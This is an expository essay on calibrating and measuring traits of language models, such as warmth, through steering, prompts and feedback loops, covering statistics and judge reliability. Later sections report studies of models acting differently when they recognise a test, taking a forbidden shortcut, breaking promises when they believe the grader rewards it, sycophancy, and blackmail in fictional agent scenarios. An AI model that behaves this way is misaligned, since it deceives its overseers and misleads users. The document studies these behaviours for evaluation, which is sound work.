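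Models have working habits that persist across tasks. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analyzed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. They found six stable traits, including how much an agent plans. The traits are stable partly because of how they were selected, since the researchers kept only the 79 of 318 measured features that were consistent across tasks and differed between models. The six traits were almost unrelated to the models' answers on a personality questionnaire, with an average absolute correlation of 0.11. The study didn't try to change any trait.

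An agent can also lose its persona because some agent programs fail to restore the system prompt when a user resumes an earlier session, according to *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026). The old messages still show the persona, but the model no longer receives the instructions as a system prompt. Whether the agent stays in character then depends on how the conversation continues.

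The most encouraging evidence on training comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that training Claude on examples of ethical advice made it less likely to resort to blackmail and similar acts in fictional agent scenarios. These behaviors are very different from everyday warmth or caution, however. On prompts, *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) examines how web-browsing agents act when their personas combine broad values with concrete preferences. There appear to be no tests that make the same change by prompt, fine-tuning and steering, then compare what the agent does with real tools.

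## Measuring, adjusting and measuring again

A change that works in short English chats may fade over a long conversation or hardly show in Swahili, so a developer has to measure it under the conditions in which people will use the model. The simplest approach is to choose a prompt or a steering strength, read some replies and make no further changes. In closed-loop measurement, the developer uses each result to adjust the prompt or strength and then measures again, until the trait is close enough to its target and the side effects are within limits. A thermostat controls a heater in the same way, by checking the temperature, while a timer follows a fixed schedule.

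### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants the assistant that discusses the café plan to be warmer, and an LLM judge scores its replies from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented.

1. Measure the unchanged model on every trait that matters. Its warmth might average 45, and 10% of its factual answers might be wrong.
2. Set a target with a tolerance, such as a warmth of 60, give or take 3 points.
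3. Set limits on side effects, such as a rise of at most 2 percentage points in factual errors and a loss of at most 3 points in candor.
4. Adjust the prompt, the training data or the steering strength, and measure again until the results meet the target and the limits.
5. Test the chosen version on held-out questions, including the languages, tasks and conversation lengths that users will bring.
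6. Repeat the test after every update to the model.

Choosing the best of several versions favors versions that scored well by luck, so the chosen version needs to be tested on held-out questions. If ten versions were equally good and each version's average score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest score would be about 3 points too high. If the chosen version fails the held-out test and the developer adjusts it again, the next test needs new held-out questions, because the old ones have now influenced the choice.

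Adjustments can overshoot, too. Suppose warmth is 40, the target is 60, and the developer thinks each unit of steering strength adds 10 points when it really adds 25. The developer raises the strength by 2 units, and warmth rises to 90. The developer then lowers it by 3 units to correct the excess, and warmth falls to 15, which is further from the target than the starting point. Smaller steps prevent this, but they require more rounds of measurement.

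### Calibrating a steering strength once

The *Persona Dosing* study follows much of this procedure. Jin and colleagues trained a small network that shifts a model's activations toward a trait described in words, leaving the model otherwise unchanged. One number sets the strength of the shift. They used seven traits, including sycophancy, humor and apathy, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

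For each trait, they measured the average score at 13 strengths on ten questions and fitted a curve $\hat{s}(u)$ that never falls as the strength $u$ rises. To produce a requested score $r$, they read the curve backward:

$$u^*(r) = \min\{u : \hat{s}(u) \ge r\}$$

If the curve passed through 50 at a strength of 1.0 and 70 at 1.5, a request for 60 would give a strength of 1.25. Requests outside the curve's range count as unreachable.

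Jin and colleagues requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for every trait, making 28 requests per model, and tested the resulting strengths on ten new questions. Qwen's sycophancy scores, for example, averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The last column of the table shows how many requests produced a score within 5 points of the target with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. These counts were calculated from the published result for each request.

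| Model | Mean error (points) | Reachable, of 28 | Reachable and coherent | Coherent and within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 22 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.7 | 14 | 13 | 8 |

The mean error was only about 5 points, but fewer than a third of all requests met both conditions. Gemma had the lowest error partly because half of its requests were unreachable and didn't count toward it. Some targets were unreachable because the method can only strengthen a trait. For example, all three models were already so optimistic that only one of the four optimism targets was reachable.

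Coherence was less dependable at high strengths. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination, Jin and colleagues considered only strengths that kept average coherence at 75 or more on the calibration questions, then chose the one with the highest trait score. On new questions, coherence stayed above that limit for all three traits on Gemma, two on Qwen and one on Llama. A setting that barely meets the limit in calibration is likely to fall below it on new questions, so a developer should leave a margin.

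The targets are also averages, and single replies can be far from them. Responding to a user message that claimed smartphones have made people worse at handling boredom, a later Llama version scored 14.6, 83.4, 85.9 and 84.3 when the requested sycophancy was 20, 40, 60 and 80. The score jumped between the first two settings and then barely changed, although these are single replies and could differ on another try.

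A calibration can go out of date. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen network further, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. The new version already averaged 80.6 at a strength of 1.18, so the old setting of 1.49 would probably have overshot by 20 points or more. They didn't test the old setting on the new version, but they remeasure the curve after each update.

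The same calibration works with an ordinary steering vector. On Qwen, the vector could reach 9 of 12 requests with a mean error of 8.2, while the trained network could reach 11 with a mean error of 6.2. Three other LLM judges rescored the replies to 17 requests that both methods could reach on Llama. Their scores showed no significant difference in accuracy, but they rated the trained network's replies 12 to 16 points more coherent.

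### Continuous feedback

Jin and colleagues measure the curve once and then rely on it. A program can instead use continuous feedback, repeatedly comparing the result with the target and correcting the strength. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) did this with small Qwen models, adjusting the strength until an average score was close enough to a requested value. The scores were calculated directly from the models' probabilities, without a judge.

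Feedback reached only 12 to 22 of 40 targets for refusal, depending on the method, and the model already met ten of the 40 without steering. On multiple-choice questions, feedback reached 38 to 47 of 48 targets when Zhang computed a separate steering direction for every test question from a matched pair of prompts. With fixed directions, which a developer could reuse on new questions, it reached 7 or 8. In half of the runs on science and mathematics questions, increasing the strength of a fixed direction steadily moved the score away from the target.

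Feedback can therefore find the best strength for a vector, but it can't make an unsuitable vector work. Side effects were also a problem. Zhang set a strict limit on how much the model's predictions could change on 32 unrelated prompts. None of the multiple-choice runs stayed within it on average, and only 4 of 24 refusal runs did.

Some researchers use "closed loop" for feedback inside the model. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat the gap between current and desired activations as an error to correct at each layer. They argue that ordinary steering is proportional control, in which the correction shrinks with the gap. This usually leaves some error. For example, if a heater's power falls to zero as a room approaches its target temperature, the room settles slightly below the target because it keeps losing heat. Nguyen and colleagues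 add a term that accumulates past errors, which removes the remaining gap, and another that limits overshoot. However, their controller doesn't use judgments of the model's replies, so the activations could reach their target while a reply was still less warm than intended.

Feedback can also act on each token as the model writes. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) warns that such feedback loops can oscillate or drift, and derives a stability condition that depends on how strongly steering affects the next token and how long the effect lasts. In robotics, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces a constant steering strength with one that responds to a measured quantity such as height. A robot's height is easy to measure while it moves, but there is no comparable way to measure the warmth of a reply while the model is still writing it.

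The nearest equivalent for prompts is *Profile-LLM* (2025), in which a language model uses earlier persona descriptions and their personality scores to write the next version. The scores rise gradually, so a developer can stop at the intended level. However, a loop that measures only the target score could cause side effects that go undetected.

### A loop that controls reading difficulty

The clearest success so far is with reading difficulty. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models for English passages at five levels, each defined as a range of US school grades. A program scored each passage by averaging the results of four readability formulas.

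With a single prompt, the passages missed the requested range 68% to 79% of the time. Passages for the two easiest levels were about 2 to 3 grades too easy, and those for the two hardest levels were about 9 to 12 grades too hard.

The loop starts with an existing passage. If the passage's score is outside the range, a model replaces words, restructures sentences, or both. The program accepts an edit only if it moves the score into the range or closer to its middle and keeps enough of the original names, numbers and keywords. The loop stops on success or after five rounds.

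| Model | Single prompt, in range | Loop, in range | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | not tested | |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not tested | 95.0% | 1.68 |

The comparison somewhat favors the loop, because the model edited an existing passage in the loop but had to write a new one when given a single prompt. The loop also allowed several attempts. If each new passage had an independent 31.6% chance of success, at least one of six attempts would succeed 90% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the errors were systematic, so new attempts at the same level would tend to miss in the same direction. The loop also needed fewer than two rounds on average, so the edits must have helped beyond giving the model another try.

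Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limitation that the loop edits a text until it passes the same test that defines success. The results show that a program can control the readability score, but nobody checked whether people found the passages easier or harder to read.

### Whether the loop would work for warmth

Unlike a readability formula, an LLM judge may give the same text different scores on different runs, and its score may depend on things other than warmth. A loop that edits until the judge's score is in range will sometimes stop because the judge made a mistake, and each additional attempt is another chance for this to happen.

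Protecting the content would also be harder. Zhou and colleagues' check would pass an edit that changed "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent", since both contain the same number. For the café plan, an edit for warmth might change "I doubt a side street will bring 200 customers a day" to "A side street could bring 200 customers a day!", which keeps the number but loses the doubt. A loop for warmth would need another judge to check candor separately.

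There are still reasons for optimism. Chang and colleagues found that a small model could often meet a request more closely when it had several attempts, so repeated measuring and adjusting could find better replies. The judge also doesn't have to be right about every reply if the developer adjusts one system prompt using the average score of several hundred. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on warmth, caution or candor, with limits on side effects and a final test by people. The procedure's success on readability makes it worth trying on these traits, but can't be used to predict how often it would work.

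### How many replies a test needs

Judged scores vary from reply to reply, so a test needs enough replies for the average to be dependable. With a standard deviation $s$, the number needed to know a mean to within $m$ points, with 95% confidence, is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{m}\right)^2$$

If the standard deviation is 20 points and the margin is 2, this gives 19.6², or about 385 replies.

The 385 replies must be independent. A developer learns less from ten answers to one question than from one answer to each of ten questions, because some questions invite more warmth than others. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, a test with ten answers per question needs about 2,120 replies to 212 questions to match 385 independent ones. Jin and colleagues tested each request on ten questions with ten answers each. Under the same assumptions, those 100 replies are equivalent to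 about 18 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. Some of their 5- to 6-point errors may therefore come from the choice of questions rather than from the calibration.

Side effects usually take more questions to check than the target does. Suppose the change raises the rate of factual errors from 10% to 12%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, $p_1$ and $p_2$, at 5% significance and 80% power is approximately

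$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

This gives about 3,800 questions for each version. Detecting a 10-point rise in warmth would take only about 63 replies from each version if the standard deviation is 20. Checking for side effects takes more questions because developers want the target to move a lot and the side effects to move very little, and the number of questions grows with the square of the precision required.

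A small test can easily miss a side effect. With 200 questions per version and an observed error rate of 10% both times, the true rate could still have risen by almost 6 points. Finding no significant change is therefore not enough to rule out a side effect. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit is safer.

Giving both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. If the change makes 3% of answers newly wrong and 1% newly right, the error rate again rises by 2 points, and about 780 questions are enough to detect it. The reduction is smaller when more answers change in both directions. If 8% became newly wrong and 6% newly right, detecting the same 2-point rise would take about 2,700 questions.

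Checking many traits requires even more questions. With 20 unaffected traits and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. Using a 0.25% level for each test would correct for this, but would raise the number of questions from 3,800 to about 7,300. A developer with a limited budget may prefer to choose a few side effects in advance and test them well.

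### Whether the judge measures the trait

More replies make a score more precise, but they can't correct a judge that measures the wrong thing. People confirmed only 38% of Arora and colleagues' empathy labels, compared with 99% for violence. In 46% of the examples, the three annotators disagreed on whether any of the listed values was present.

For empathy, the model likely applied a lower standard than the annotators did. Disagreement among the annotators is probably not the main cause, because their labels overlapped about as much on the empathy examples as on the deception examples, where they confirmed 97%.

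A lenient judge makes changes look smaller. Suppose it detects 90% of empathetic replies but also labels 50% of the others as empathetic. If a change raises the true share from 20% to 40%, the judge's figure rises only from 58% to 66%. The 20-point gain appears as 8 points, and detecting it takes about seven times as many replies as it would with a perfect judge.

Developers can correct for this by having people label a random sample of replies. If the judge finds the trait in a share $q$ of replies, with a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the estimated true share is

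$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, (0.58 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) recovers the correct 20%. The sample has to include replies from before and after the change, because the change can affect the judge's error rates. An assistant that has learned to flatter might trigger far more false alarms for empathy. The correction also assumes the human labels are correct, which is doubtful when people disagree this often. Clearer definitions or direct comparisons of two replies may help. A developer who wants users to experience more warmth could also ask users whether they do.

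### Models that notice they are being tested

A score can be accurate for the test and still mislead about ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the card mainly for giving little information about how the model's behavior changed as a result.

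*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment using a task that tempts an agent to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work, which peralice calls very tentative, covers one kind of task, chosen because it was likely to show an effect.

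Nothing similar is known about warmth. A question about a café looks like ordinary use, so a model may be less likely to treat it as a test, but a few hundred questions in the same format could make the test detectable.

Developers can add a sentence about testing, as in the Fable experiment, and see whether the score changes. If it does, the ordinary score may not reflect how the model behaves in use. If the score stays the same, the model may already have recognized the test without the added sentence. Test questions drawn from real conversations are harder to recognize, though privacy limits how many a developer can use. A developer with access to the activations can also suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test and repeat the test, as Anthropic did for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. This is a form of activation steering, so it can have side effects.

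### Training a model to please its judge

Training on ratings is also a feedback loop. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes human ratings as the signal and reinforcement learning as the controller. The loop pushes the model toward whatever earns high ratings. If OpenAI's explanation is right, this is how the GPT-4o update of April 2025 became sycophantic.

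A model might learn the more general skill of working out what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave the copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often the copies broke it.

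| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. An ordinary test would miss this, because a model that is honest regardless of the grader gives the same answers as one that is honest only because the grader favors honesty. Retraining might not remove this dependence. Højmark and colleagues point out that penalizing a bad answer may only teach the second kind of model what the grader rewards in that setting.

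These results come from heavy reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, so they don't show that a short round of fine-tuning for warmth would have the same effect. Using a judge to choose between a few system prompts involves much less optimization for the judge's score and doesn't change the model, but a prompt can still win because the judge happens to give exaggerated responses higher scores.

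A developer can reduce the risk by running the final test with a judge from another company and human raters, and never using their scores to make adjustments. If the scores from the judge in the loop keep rising but the outside scores don't, the developer should stop and go back to an earlier version. But language models often favor similar responses, so the second judge may reward the same exaggerations as the first. An outside judge also can't detect a model that behaves well whenever it is graded. Højmark and colleagues' method is designed for that case, but it requires extra training runs for every version tested.

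### What developers measure before a release

Large developers publish system cards, reports that describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through before release. The cards from 2025 and 2026 include several measurements that matter for expressed values:

- Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers honesty, sycophancy and awareness of being tested.
- Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with three earlier models in July 2026, using an automated audit of behavior. It scored better than all three on a variety of measures.
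- In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an earlier Opus model on overall misaligned behavior in the same kind of audit.
- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether good behavior carries over to new situations, and of how often the model reasons about how it will be graded.

The closest example of closed-loop measurement is Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5. It reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ("wet blanket") replies increased slightly. That increase is plausibly a side effect of the intended reduction in sycophancy. The card's summary gives no target or limit for either change, so a reader can't tell whether the increase was acceptable under a standard set beforehand.

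OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before employees can use it internally. The evaluation is meant to catch dangerous behavior, so a model with a slightly cold or overly cautious manner would presumably still pass. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.
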